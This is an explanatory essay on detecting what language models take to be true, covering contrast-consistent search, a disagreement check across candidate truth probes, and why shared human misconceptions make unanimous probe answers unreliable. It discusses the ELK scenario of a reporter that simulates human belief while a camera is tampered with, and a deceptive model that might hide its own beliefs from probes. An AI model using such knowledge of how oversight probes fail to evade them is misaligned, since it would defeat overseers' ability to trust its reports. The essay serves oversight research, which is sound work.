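# Shared errors among candidate truth features, and why their agreement can mislead

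## What are candidate truth features, and what is a disagreement check meant to do?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and what it writes is not a reliable guide to what is true. A model that imitates people can repeat their misconceptions, and one rewarded for answers that human raters like can learn to write answers that only look right, especially on questions the raters cannot judge. One line of research therefore looks for signs of truth and falsehood in the numbers the network computes as it produces an answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) showed a way to do this without true-or-false answers from people. The idea of comparing several candidate truth features comes from that paper and from a plan its first author, Collin Burns, sketched for much stronger models.

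### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

When a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Burns and colleagues usually took the activations at the last token in the last layer, which gave them one list per text.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a yes-or-no property from such a list. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results, and convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the output depends on how far a text's activations lie along it. The probe does not change the language model.

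Researchers ordinarily train a probe on statements already labelled true or false. This works where people know the answers. On harder questions the labels would be missing or wrong, and a probe that learns from wrong labels may reproduce the errors. Burns and colleagues replaced the labels with the logical rule that the answer to a clear-cut question cannot be both "yes" and "no". For example, a researcher can append "Yes" to one copy of the question "Are cats mammals?" and "No" to another, which gives two texts called a contrast pair. One is true and the other is false, and the researcher does not need to know which.

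The two texts in each pair also differ because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and a search could easily find that difference instead of truth. So before training, Burns and colleagues averaged the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracted that average from each "Yes" text's activations. They did the same for the "No" texts. The remaining difference within a pair should then mostly concern truth.

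### How contrast-consistent search works

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a probe that treats contrast pairs the way truth would. Write x⁺ for the text ending in "Yes", x⁻ for the text ending in "No", and p for the probe's output, read as the probability that a text is true. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

- consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
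- confidence: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term rewards a probe whose two probabilities add up to one. A useless probe can satisfy it perfectly by giving 0.5 to everything. The confidence term rules that out by rewarding a probe for assigning a probability close to zero to at least one of the two texts, which means classifying that text as false. A probe that gives 0 to everything would satisfy the confidence term, but the consistency term penalises it.

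| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The top two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues scored both options on their test questions and kept the better one, so none of their probes could score below 50%. They also outlined a way to choose between the options without labels, using statements joined by "and". *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false model output, still runs CCS with the original loss and uses labelled training examples to make the choice.

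Across ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the models directly and corrected for their bias toward one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. These averages cover five models and exclude a sixth whose training had included most of the datasets. The researchers also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this lowered accuracy from direct asking from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the activations held usable information that the written answers did not reflect.

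The logical rule may deserve less credit for CCS's success than it first received. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes with one term of the loss at a time. On a set of film reviews, the full loss gave 87% accuracy, the confidence term alone 81%, and the consistency term alone only 60%. They traced this to variance. The confidence term steers the search toward directions along which the activations vary a lot between texts, and in well-made contrast pairs, the property that flips within each pair is often one of those directions. CCS therefore tends to find a salient feature, meaning one so prominent in the activations that a search without labels finds it first. Newer label-free methods also depend on salience. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that searches for a set of labels that fit together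 according to the model. It did no better than guessing when the better of two poems was arbitrarily defined as the one that mentioned the sun.

### Burns's plan for stronger models

On the questions in these experiments, what people say is nearly always true. For a model with more knowledge than people, what people say and what is true would differ more often, and it would then matter which of the two a probe has found.

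A truth-like feature is any property represented in a model's activations that follows the same consistency rules as truth, such as giving opposite answers to a statement and its negation. A human-belief feature is a truth-like feature that tracks what people, or some group of them, would say is true. A model-belief feature tracks what the model itself takes to be true, which may differ from human opinion and may be wrong. The word "belief" is used loosely here. Burns did not claim that the models of 2022 had beliefs in a meaningful sense, and he guessed that their truth-like features corresponded, very roughly, to what a person would say.

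His plan for a model far beyond human knowledge rested on four hypotheses, each building on the one before.

His first assumption was that such a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features. Representing whether a statement is true, or whether a person would think it is true, helps a network predict text, but working out on every input whether Bill Gates in particular would agree is of little use unless the prompt asks for that.

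The second hypothesis was that researchers could list all of these features. CCS finds one, and a further search could look for another that has a low loss and is uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on until nothing consistent is left. Schouten and Bloem have since done something close to this in a single calculation by restating the search as an eigenvalue problem. The solution is a set of directions, each with a number for how strongly it reverses within contrast pairs. One of their datasets covers everyday cause and effect, with items such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 a.m. CCS mostly did no better than chance on it. The top direction tracked whether the proposed answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. Stopping there would have missed the second direction, which separated right from wrong answers with 70% accuracy.

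Third, Burns supposed that one item on the list would be the model-belief feature. He argued that if a very capable model is given a series of questions that no person can answer, each with its correct answer, and then one more question, it should predict another correct answer. To do so, the network would have to compute whether a possible answer is true, much as it already computes whether a review is favourable in order to predict the next sentence. Burns was about 75 to 80% confident that models would represent truth in this way, though most of that confidence depended on allowing developers to prompt or retrain a model until it did.

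If all this holds, researchers need very little extra information to pick the right feature. With two features on the list, one bit (a single yes-or-no fact) decides between them. Burns usually imagined needing one to three bits, and thought that even ten, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would not make much difference. The fourth hypothesis was that researchers could supply these bits without labels. For example, they could pick questions so hard that people have no opinion. On those questions, the human-belief feature should be near 50/50 while the model-belief feature gives a confident answer, although it is disputed whether this separates the two in general.

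People can also supply trusted labels, the few answers they are sure of. These labels show which end of a probe's scale means "true" and rule out features that fail on easy cases. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple factual statements that separated true from false almost perfectly from the network's fourth layer onward, but got the negated versions of those statements almost exactly backwards between layers 4 and 10. A handful of negated sentences with known answers is enough to rule out such a probe. A truth-like feature that passes both the consistency rules and the trusted labels is a candidate, meaning that it might be the one that tracks what the model takes to be true.

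### Keeping every survivor

A mistake in the last step of the plan does the most harm. If the researcher picks the wrong candidate, a human-belief feature supplies every answer from then on, and nothing in its output reveals the mistake. A more cautious variant skips this step. The researcher keeps every surviving candidate and uses them all to answer each new question. The disagreement check is the rule that the system accepts an answer if all the candidates give it, and flags the question for a person if any two differ.

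Coverage and selective risk describe how such a rule performs. Coverage is the share of questions for which the system accepts an answer, and selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Adding a candidate can lower coverage but cannot raise it, because a new candidate can add a disagreement but cannot remove an existing one.

The check does not strictly need a complete list of candidate features, which could be very long. Suppose a model stored each of d facts in a separate activation, +1 when the text affirms the fact and −1 when it denies it. Any choice of a plus or minus sign for each fact then gives a direction that reverses between a statement and its negation, so there are 2^d truth-like features, and ten facts are enough to reach Burns's 1,024. Real networks are unlikely to be laid out so neatly, but, as Schouten and Bloem note, Farquhar and colleagues proved in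 2023 that CCS can settle on features other than truth. Instead of listing every feature, a researcher can search directly for one that disagrees. To check whether a proposed action is safe, the researcher trains a probe to be as consistent as possible while forcing it to label this action differently from actions that are obviously safe. If training finds a consistent and salient probe, the system flags the action. If it finds none, every reasonable candidate agrees that the action is safe. This method produces false alarms, since the system also flags an action that looks bad to people but that the model correctly takes to be harmless.

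The rule is older than language models. Learning theorists call the set of all classifiers that fit the labelled examples the version space, and *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes a well-known strategy that predicts only when every classifier in that set agrees. For example, everything above some unknown cut-off on a scale might be "yes". If 3 is a known "no" and 7 a known "yes", the cut-off must lie between them. Every classifier that fits these examples labels 2 "no" and 9 "yes", so the strategy answers for those points, but it abstains on 5 because the classifiers disagree there.

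The hope behind the disagreement check rests on a guarantee that comes with this strategy. Suppose the correct classifier is somewhere in the version space, which theorists call the realizable case. When all the survivors agree, the correct one agrees too, so their shared answer is correct even if nobody knows which survivor is the correct one. Selective risk is then zero, as *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) sets out. However, the guarantee doesn't ensure any minimum coverage. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) credits the strategy to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and a co-author, and cites a theorem there in which the rule accepts nothing. A recent version for images, in Khosravani's *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026), certifies that every classifier meeting certain constraints gives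 the same label. Whether that label is correct depends on further conditions, which Khosravani treats separately.

The same reasoning can be applied to truth features when the user does not know which candidate is the model-belief feature but expects it to be among the survivors. If the surviving candidates give the same answer, the user takes it to be the model's own view and trusts it as much as the model's knowledge deserves. If they give different answers, perhaps because a human-belief feature differs from the model-belief feature, a person investigates. Human review is then limited to questions where the model may have knowledge that people lack.

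Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related idea in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They list human beliefs among the features that may be more salient to a model than truth, and they combined up to 256 label-free probes in the hope that at least one would be right. Their ensembles add the probes' scores to produce a single answer, whereas the disagreement check keeps the answers separate and acts on their differences. Combining probes helped with some misleading features but did not reliably solve the problem. Both approaches need the set to include a feature that tracks the truth.

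## How can all the candidates agree on a false answer?

The disagreement check can accept a false answer when no candidate in the set tracks the truth on the question asked. This can come about in four steps:

1. A search finds several truth-like features in a model's activations, and each of them tracks what some group of people believes. The search misses the model-belief feature, or the model has none.
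2. Researchers compare the features with trusted labels. People can supply these labels only for questions they can answer, and on such questions human belief and truth nearly coincide. All the features pass and become candidates.
3. Someone asks a question on which people share a misconception.
4. Every candidate gives the popular answer. There is no disagreement to flag, so the system accepts it.

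To the user, this shared error looks the same as agreement on a correct answer.

A human-belief feature does no harm if the set also contains a correct feature. The candidates can all agree on a false answer only if the correct feature is missing, because the search never found it or something later removed it.

### Direct translators and human simulators

A thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why human-belief features pass the usual tests. An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned series of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. The owners approve the plan if the diamond stays in place in the predicted video. However, a plan could also keep the diamond on screen by tampering with the camera while a thief takes the diamond. To predict that video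 correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the fact that the camera no longer shows the room. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report facts like this one.

The proposed solution adds a second part, called a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" A probe on a language model's activations is a simple kind of reporter. The owners train the reporter on situations where people can be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly when people can't be sure.

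Training could produce two very different reporters. A direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out about the vault into human terms. A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. If a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond, and we ask whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". In the training situations people can see what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score, and the labels give no reason to prefer the direct translator.

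Labels from better-informed people can rule out some reporters that simulate a person, but not all of them. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. A human operator tampers with the camera through flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the labels, training will penalize a reporter that simulates the observer, because it gets this case wrong. But a reporter that simulates a person who checks for all hundred flaws gets it right. That reporter can pass all of training and still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

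The same thing can happen with a longer series of improvements. In a later contest for solutions to ELK, some entrants proposed training on the judgements of more and more careful overseers, hoping that the reporter would generalize from the series to the truth. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* point out that training could instead produce a simulator of an even more careful overseer, whom a clever enough trick would still deceive.

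A linear probe is far too simple to simulate a person, but it can read off what people would say, because a model that predicts human text already needs to represent that. Christiano and colleagues discuss this kind of reuse in an appendix, but they concentrate on reporters that do the simulating themselves, because measures against reuse wouldn't stop those. For probes, reuse is more likely. A probe behaves like a human simulator if it reads a human-belief feature, and like a direct translator if it reads the model-belief feature.

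### How many labels does it take to remove a human-belief feature?

A trusted label can remove a human-belief feature only if the feature gets the labelled question wrong and the labellers know the right answer. Suppose researchers label 100 questions drawn independently at random, and this condition holds for 1% of the questions they draw from. The probability that none of the labels removes the feature is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If there were 100 such features, about 37 would survive on average.

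For a share q of separating questions and n labels, the probability is (1 − q)^n:

| Share of labelled questions that separate the feature from the truth | Chance that 100 labels all miss the difference | Labels needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

The bottom row applies to any feature that tracks the labellers' beliefs. Each label records something the labellers are sure of, so such a feature agrees with every label.

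Researchers can do better than random sampling by deliberately including known misconceptions. This would raise the share of separating questions and fairly quickly remove features that track popular opinion. It only works for misconceptions that somebody has already discovered, though, and labellers can't include the ones they hold themselves. Removing a human-belief feature also doesn't add a correct one. Suppose the search found only human-belief features. If the labels removed them all, the researchers would have an empty set and know that something had gone wrong. If the labels removed popular opinion but left several versions of expert opinion, the researchers would see no sign of a problem, even though none of the remaining features tracked the truth.

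### When the labellers share the misconception

A wrong label can also lead researchers to discard the correct feature. Suppose they discard every feature that contradicts a trusted label, and one of those labels records a misconception. If the model-belief feature gives the correct answer, it contradicts the label and the researchers discard it. They keep a human-belief feature that reflects the same misconception because it agrees with the label.

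By the same arithmetic as before, labelling errors can eliminate the correct feature. If the labellers are wrong about 1% of the questions and the model-belief feature is right about all of them, that feature has a 37% chance of matching all of 100 labels and just under a 5% chance of matching all of 299. Collecting more labels, the usual remedy for weak evidence, therefore makes researchers more likely to discard the correct feature.

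Random slips are less of a problem than misconceptions. If a labeller presses the wrong key, the label contradicts both the human-belief features and the model-belief feature, whereas a label based on a misconception contradicts only the features that don't share it. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about training reporters, where a human simulator can copy any systematic error in the labels and score better than a direct translator.

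They suggest several ways to limit the damage. Training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse than some alternative. A separate AI system could point out how a label might be wrong, so that an unsure labeller can withdraw it. Researchers could also look for the few labels that have an unusually large effect on the reporter, then recheck them or leave them out. If training takes 10,000 labels, the error rate has to be well below one in 10,000. They think careful work could probably achieve this, and they regard choosing between two reporters with identical scores as the harder problem.

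A disagreement check can more simply allow a few mismatches. With 100 labels and a 1% rate of mistaken ones, a rule that allows up to three mismatches keeps the correct feature about 98% of the time. It also keeps more human-belief features, and perhaps some useless ones, so the system will flag more questions. That is acceptable because the check needs the correct feature to be among those kept, but nobody has to know which one it is. Strict elimination makes more sense for a researcher who has to end up with a single feature.

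### Four statements in 1840

A shared error is easier to see in an old example, because we now know who was right. Suppose a researcher in 1840 could run the check on a language model trained on the writing of the time. The search finds three features that track lay belief, one each for townspeople, farmers and newspaper readers. Later, the researcher adds a feature that tracks what scholars believe. The numbers in the table are invented. Each is a probability that the statement is true, and anything above 0.5 counts as "true".

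| Statement | Townspeople | Farmers | Newspaper readers | Result with lay belief only | Scholars | Result with scholars added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lump of iron sinks in water | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | No flag, correct | 0.99 | No flag, correct |
| A whale is a fish | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | No flag, wrong | 0.04 | Flag |
| Cholera spreads through foul air and never through drinking water | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | No flag, wrong | 0.90 | No flag, wrong |
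| The number of stars in the Milky Way is even | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.52 | Flag | 0.49 | Flag |

On the iron statement, everyone is right and the system accepts the correct answer.

Many people in 1840 counted whales as fish, although naturalists had classed them as mammals since the eighteenth century. The three lay candidates agree that whales are fish, so the system accepts the claim. The scholars' feature disagrees, so adding it as a candidate produces the flag the researcher wants.

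Adding the scholars doesn't help with the cholera statement. The leading medical explanation at the time blamed miasma, or foul air from rotting matter. Physicians gave it up later in the century, after investigators had traced the disease to contaminated water and then to a bacterium. In 1840, features for the physicians of London, Paris and Vienna might all have given the same wrong answer. The check would need a candidate that didn't depend on medical opinion. If the model had worked out from records of deaths and wells that water carried the disease, its model-belief feature might give this statement a probability of 0.1, and the system would flag it. But if the model had absorbed the medical opinion of the day, even a perfect reading of its beliefs would give the wrong answer.

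Whether the overseers are wrong can depend on how a statement is worded. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that attributes flu to viruses while its overseers attribute it to miasma. They argue that questions about miasma have no clear correct answer because the concept is too vague. If ten people fell ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the system to agree that miasma was present, since that is the overseers' word for whatever spreads the illness. Whether drinking water can spread cholera is a more definite question, and the overseers could be plainly wrong about it.

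Nobody has an opinion on whether the number of stars is even, so all four features give probabilities close to 0.5. The system flags the question only because some of them happen to be just below 0.5 and others just above. If all four had been 0.51, the system would have accepted "true" without any evidence. A sensible version of the check would treat any probability near 0.5 as no answer and refer the question to a person, although this would help the person little, since they already knew that nobody could answer it.

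A set containing only human-belief features therefore flags cases where groups of people disagree or have no opinion, which people can often notice without looking inside a model. It misses cases where everyone is confident and wrong, which is where a more knowledgeable model would have been most useful.

### Does selecting for agreement favour the truth?

Several entrants in the ELK contest proposed training many reporters on different data, or from different random starting points, and selecting those that agree with the rest. The Alignment Research Center objects that this can help only if the group already contains direct translators, and it thinks getting even one into the group is most of the problem. Some entrants hoped to do that by giving each reporter a random subset of the predictor's activations, but this has its own difficulties.

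It also warns that selecting for agreement may favour human simulators. Suppose a group has nine simulators of the same typical person and one direct translator. When a thief hacks the camera, each simulator agrees with eight of the nine other reporters, and the translator agrees with none. Keeping only the reporters that agree most with the others would discard the translator, the only honest one. Simulators could well outnumber translators, because the difficulty of simulating a person depends on how complicated that person's picture of the world is, while translation gets harder as the predictor gets more complex. If the predictor is large enough, training may find a simulator more easily than a translator.

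This warning doesn't apply to the disagreement check, which keeps the translator and flags the question because of the translator's answer. The more basic objection applies to both methods, since ten simulators of the same person will agree whichever method is used.

Christiano and colleagues recommend something close to the disagreement check for practical use. They would train a wide variety of reporters and treat a plan as problematic if any one of them reports tampering, even if the others disagree. They reason that a reporter that does well in training and fails later is most likely simulating people, so an alarming answer that a person wouldn't have given deserves attention. They add that this reasoning fails if developers train reporters to give alarming answers, or to differ for its own sake. The approach also depends on at least one reporter detecting the problem.

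Agreement may be more informative under one proposal, in which reporters with different starting points and opposed rewards debate what the predictor has worked out. Translators should agree quickly because they all draw on the same predictor. Simulators should find it harder, because each has to build its own model of a person and the opposed rewards should push these models apart. The simulators would then either contradict one another or use a lot of computation to agree, and a penalty on computation would put them at a disadvantage.

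The whale statement is a counterexample because the three lay features give the same false answer without any coordination. They track different groups of people, but those groups share the misconception. Simulators are likely to diverge where people's opinions vary or are vague. They agree most easily on beliefs that nearly everyone holds, and opposed rewards could change that only by pushing a simulator away from accurate simulation.

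The proposal, which is an argument without an experiment, acknowledges part of this problem. It concedes that a debate among simulators is no better than a single reporter if they arrive at nearly identical models of people, and that the penalty on computation may be too weak. Even if answering hypothetical questions, dealing with objections and reaching a consensus each multiplied a simulator's computation by ten, a simulator that started out 10^20 times smaller than a translator would still have an enormous advantage.

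Debate might help more through follow-up questions, which can expose patterns that a single answer would hide. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a harmless-looking action is really the first step in corrupting the camera. Given this action, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault really stopping the thief, so the video has about a 50% chance of showing the diamond. A person who doesn't understand the action puts both chances at 1%. If the video then shows the diamond, this person considers the two explanations equally likely.

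A human simulator reports about a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe. It almost never reports both together, although two independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. A direct translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the diamond is safe, and shows no such gap between the expected and reported rates of coincidence. An investigator could treat the gap as a sign of simulation.

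However, three simulators of the same person would all report 25% and 25%, so comparing them would reveal nothing. The evidence comes from comparing one reporter's answers across many situations. Even that may be unreliable, because a more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to produce the expected pattern.

### Questions on which people have no opinion

Burns proposed using questions too hard for people to pick out the model-belief feature, because human-belief features should be unsure about them. A commenter under his post replied that people are often confident when they shouldn't be. They may think they have all the relevant information when someone has deceived them, or they may overlook a subtle fact that the model has picked up. A feature that tracks their beliefs would then be confident too. Burns agreed that there are plenty of such cases, but answered that researchers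 can use whatever examples they like at this step, so they can choose questions on which they know people have no real opinion. The commenter accepted that this might work.

It is a good answer for Burns's purpose, which was to pick one feature from a list. Suppose the model of 1840 has learned enough geology to tell whether there is iron ore under a field that nobody has surveyed. The features for townspeople, farmers, newspaper readers and scholars would all be close to 0.5, so a fifth feature at 0.95 would stand out. A few such questions could be enough to identify it, and the researcher could then use it alone, without a disagreement check.

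The method still requires that the model-belief feature be on the list and that no group of people have an opinion on the chosen questions. If only the lay groups were unsure, the scholars' feature would stand out just as the model-belief feature does. Burns also considered that a model might represent what a misaligned AI system would say. Such a system could be confident on hard questions too, and he thought its answers would be harder to tell apart from the model's own beliefs. The commenter still worried that a deceptive model might compute only what a person would believe, leaving no model-belief feature to find.

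The disagreement check has to work under different conditions, because users choose the questions they ask. Some of these will be questions that people are confidently wrong about. When a user asks about cholera, all four human-belief features give a probability of about 0.9, and their uncertain results on the iron ore question don't change that. Sending every uncertain case to a person wouldn't help, because the candidates' answers here aren't uncertain. Users can't set such questions aside in advance either, because people who hold a misconception think they already know the answer.

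If the set includes the model-belief feature and the model has learned how cholera spreads, that feature gives a different answer from the others and the system flags the question, even if no one has identified which feature tracks the model's belief. If the feature is missing, questions on which people have no opinion may help a researcher notice its absence, but they don't supply the missing answer about cholera.

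## How much evidence is agreement when errors are shared?

When four candidates agree that cholera spreads only through foul air, how far a user should trust them depends on how often they make the same mistake. Nobody can work out how often that happens from their answers alone.

### Why the answers alone cannot reveal a unanimous error

Suppose several candidates have answered a thousand questions and all of them rate a particular statement as true. Suppose also that every answer would be the same if the statement were false. A rule that uses only the answers must then give the same output in both cases. If it accepts the statement when it is true, it also accepts it when it is false, and if it flags the statement when it is false, it raises a false alarm when it is true.

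The same argument applies to more elaborate rules, such as those that use the candidates' probabilities, give some candidates more weight, or look for patterns across all thousand questions. It also applies if the rule tosses a coin, because the chance of a flag would be the same in both worlds. To do better, a rule needs an input that would change if the statement were false, such as a trusted label or a candidate whose answer follows the truth on that question.

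Disagreement does carry information, because two candidates that give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question cannot both be right. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, built a formal logic on this asymmetry between agreement and disagreement. The method takes how often each classifier chose each answer on a test and computes every arithmetically possible combination of scores.

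Suppose two candidates answer ten yes-or-no questions and disagree on four. On each of those four, one of them is wrong, so they have made at least four errors between them. At least one candidate has therefore made two or more, and they can't both be over 80% accurate. If they had agreed on all ten questions, they would have the same score, which could be anything from zero to ten.

Corrada-Emmanuel used this logic to build an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the program checks every possible make-up of the answer key, meaning how many times each answer is correct. If no make-up lets all the classifiers reach the minimum, at least one must fall below it. The demonstration used 25 comparisons between chatbot answers, graded by GPT-4 and by the creators of the benchmark. Each grade was "first is better", "second is better" or "tie", so there were 351 possible make-ups. None of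 them let both graders score above 46% on all three grades.

If the test has a correct answer key, this alarm never goes off by mistake. But Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) notes that it gives no warning when all the experts agree on a mistaken answer key. Adding human labels doesn't necessarily help, because the logic treats them as one more set of answers, and labels that contain the same misconception will agree with the experts.

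The proof rules out certainty, but a unanimous answer can still be strong evidence if shared errors are rare. Estimating how strong requires assumptions about how the candidates make errors.

### A model with shared misconceptions

In a simple model, a fraction c of questions involve misconceptions, and every candidate gets these wrong. On the remaining questions, each of k candidates errs independently with probability e. We use c = 5% and e = 10% as illustrative values, not measurements.

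Out of 1,000 questions, 50 are misconceptions and 950 are ordinary. With three candidates, all three are right on an ordinary question with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, which gives about 693 questions. All three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, which gives about one question. They also agree on the wrong answer to all 50 misconceptions. The disagreement check therefore accepts about 744 answers, of which about 51 (6.9%) are wrong.

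In general, all the candidates are wrong on a fraction c + (1 − c)e^k of questions and all are right on a fraction (1 − c)(1 − e)^k. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives:

P(wrong | unanimous) = [c + (1 − c)e^k] / [c + (1 − c)(e^k + (1 − e)^k)]

The table compares this with a model that has no misconceptions (c = 0) and with a rule that accepts the majority answer to every question, breaking ties at random.

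| Candidates | Questions accepted by the disagreement check | Accepted answers that are wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong if c = 0 | Majority answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 14.5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 74% | 6.9% | 0.14% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 61% | 8.2% | 0.002% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 38% | 13.1% | practically 0 | 5.1% |
| 20 | 17% | 30.2% | practically 0 | 5.0% |

With three candidates, the misconceptions make a unanimous answer about 50 times as likely to be wrong. A researcher might correctly measure each candidate's overall error rate, 14.5%, and still miss the problem. If three candidates with this rate erred independently on every question, only 0.49% of their unanimous answers would be wrong.

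After three candidates, adding more of the same kind makes a unanimous answer more likely to be wrong. The first few filter out nearly all the independent errors, so a new candidate mostly breaks up correct agreements by making its own mistakes on ordinary questions. The number of correct answers accepted falls from 693 with three candidates to 331 with ten and 115 with twenty. All 50 misconceptions are still accepted because the candidates never disagree about them. With twelve candidates, a unanimous answer is more likely to be wrong than an answer from one candidate alone. With 28, more than half of the unanimous answers are wrong.

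Adding candidates slightly reduces the number of wrong answers accepted, from 51 with three candidates to 50 with twenty. But the system flags 835 questions instead of 256, and none of the misconceptions are among them. Human reviewers have three times as much work and still never see the questions on which they are mistaken.

A majority rule behaves differently because a single mistaken candidate can't overturn the result. As k grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on ordinary questions but is still always wrong on misconceptions, so its error rate levels off near c. Adding more candidates then stops helping, but it doesn't make the majority answer less reliable.

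### How much depends on the assumptions?

The sharp rise in the table depends on every candidate getting every misconception wrong. Suppose instead that each candidate errs on a misconception with probability m, independently of the others. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong then becomes:

| Chance that a candidate errs on a misconception (m) | 3 candidates | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
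|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.9% | 13.1% | 30.2% |
| 95% | 6.0% | 8.3% | 13.4% |
| 90% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

The 90% row is flat because candidates at that rate are wrong on misconceptions as consistently as they are right on ordinary questions. Adding more candidates makes unanimity less reassuring above 90% and more reassuring below it. For features that track the beliefs of similar groups of people, m could be close to 100% on a belief that nearly everyone holds. Including even one dissenting candidate helps a lot, since a candidate that was right about every misconception would remove all 50 errors.

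The candidates may also be more accurate on ordinary questions than the model assumes, because they have already passed a test against trusted labels. If e is 1%, a candidate rarely disagrees when the others are correct. About 5.1% of unanimous answers are then wrong with three candidates, and 6.0% with twenty. The error rate rises only slightly as candidates are added, but it still doesn't fall below c.

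The value of c matters more, and it depends on what people ask. With three candidates and e back at 10%, 1.5% of unanimous answers are wrong if misconceptions make up 1% of questions, and 13.3% are wrong if misconceptions make up 10%. A user who mostly asks about disputed science could have a very different c from one who asks about capital cities.

The model also divides questions into only two kinds, but some ordinary questions are harder than others. Probes that read the same activations may also share mistakes unrelated to popular belief. Both would make the candidates' errors more correlated.

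### Questions that are hard for everyone

Software engineers met a similar problem when they tried to use redundancy to make critical programs more reliable. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. If two programs each failed on one input in 1,000 and their failures were independent, both would fail on only one input in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this calculation can be far too optimistic even when the teams work entirely separately.

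They imagined a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion whose programs would fail on it. This proportion measures how difficult the input is. If we pick two programs at random, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives the theorem:

P(both wrong) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

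The second step is the definition of variance. Since a variance can't be negative, two programs fail together at least as often as independence would predict. The two rates are equal only if θ is the same for practically every input, so difficulty creates dependence only when it varies between inputs.

In the misconception model, θ is 1 for 5% of questions and 0.1 for the other 95%, so its average is 0.145. If errors were independent, two candidates would both be wrong on 0.145² = 0.0210 of questions. The actual rate is the average of θ², which is (0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0595, almost three times as high. The difference, 0.0385, is the variance of θ. If one candidate is wrong, the chance that a second is also wrong rises from 14.5% to 41%. This happens even though the candidates don't influence each other, because an error by the first makes it more likely that the question involves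 a misconception, on which the second would also be wrong.

Engineers have had more trouble applying the theorem than accepting it. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the assumption of independent failures has proved untenable, and that it is hard to assess how dependent a given system's failures are. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual because its key variance term is so difficult to estimate. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) counted 429 coincident failures among programs written by coding agents, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent.

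The theorem also assumes that the programs are a random sample from a single population. A search for truth-like features works differently, particularly if it rejects features correlated with those it has already found, and it might produce more varied candidates than random sampling would. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* provides some precedent. It extended the theory to programs developed by different methods and found that using different methods lowers the probability of simultaneous failure.

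### How many independent votes are ten candidates worth?

A common way to summarise dependence is to ask how many independent votes would be as informative as k correlated ones. Suppose each candidate's error is recorded as 1 for wrong and 0 for right, with variance v, and any two candidates' errors have correlation ρ. The average of k such records has variance (v/k)[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. The average of n independent records has variance v/n. Setting these equal gives the effective number of votes:

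n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

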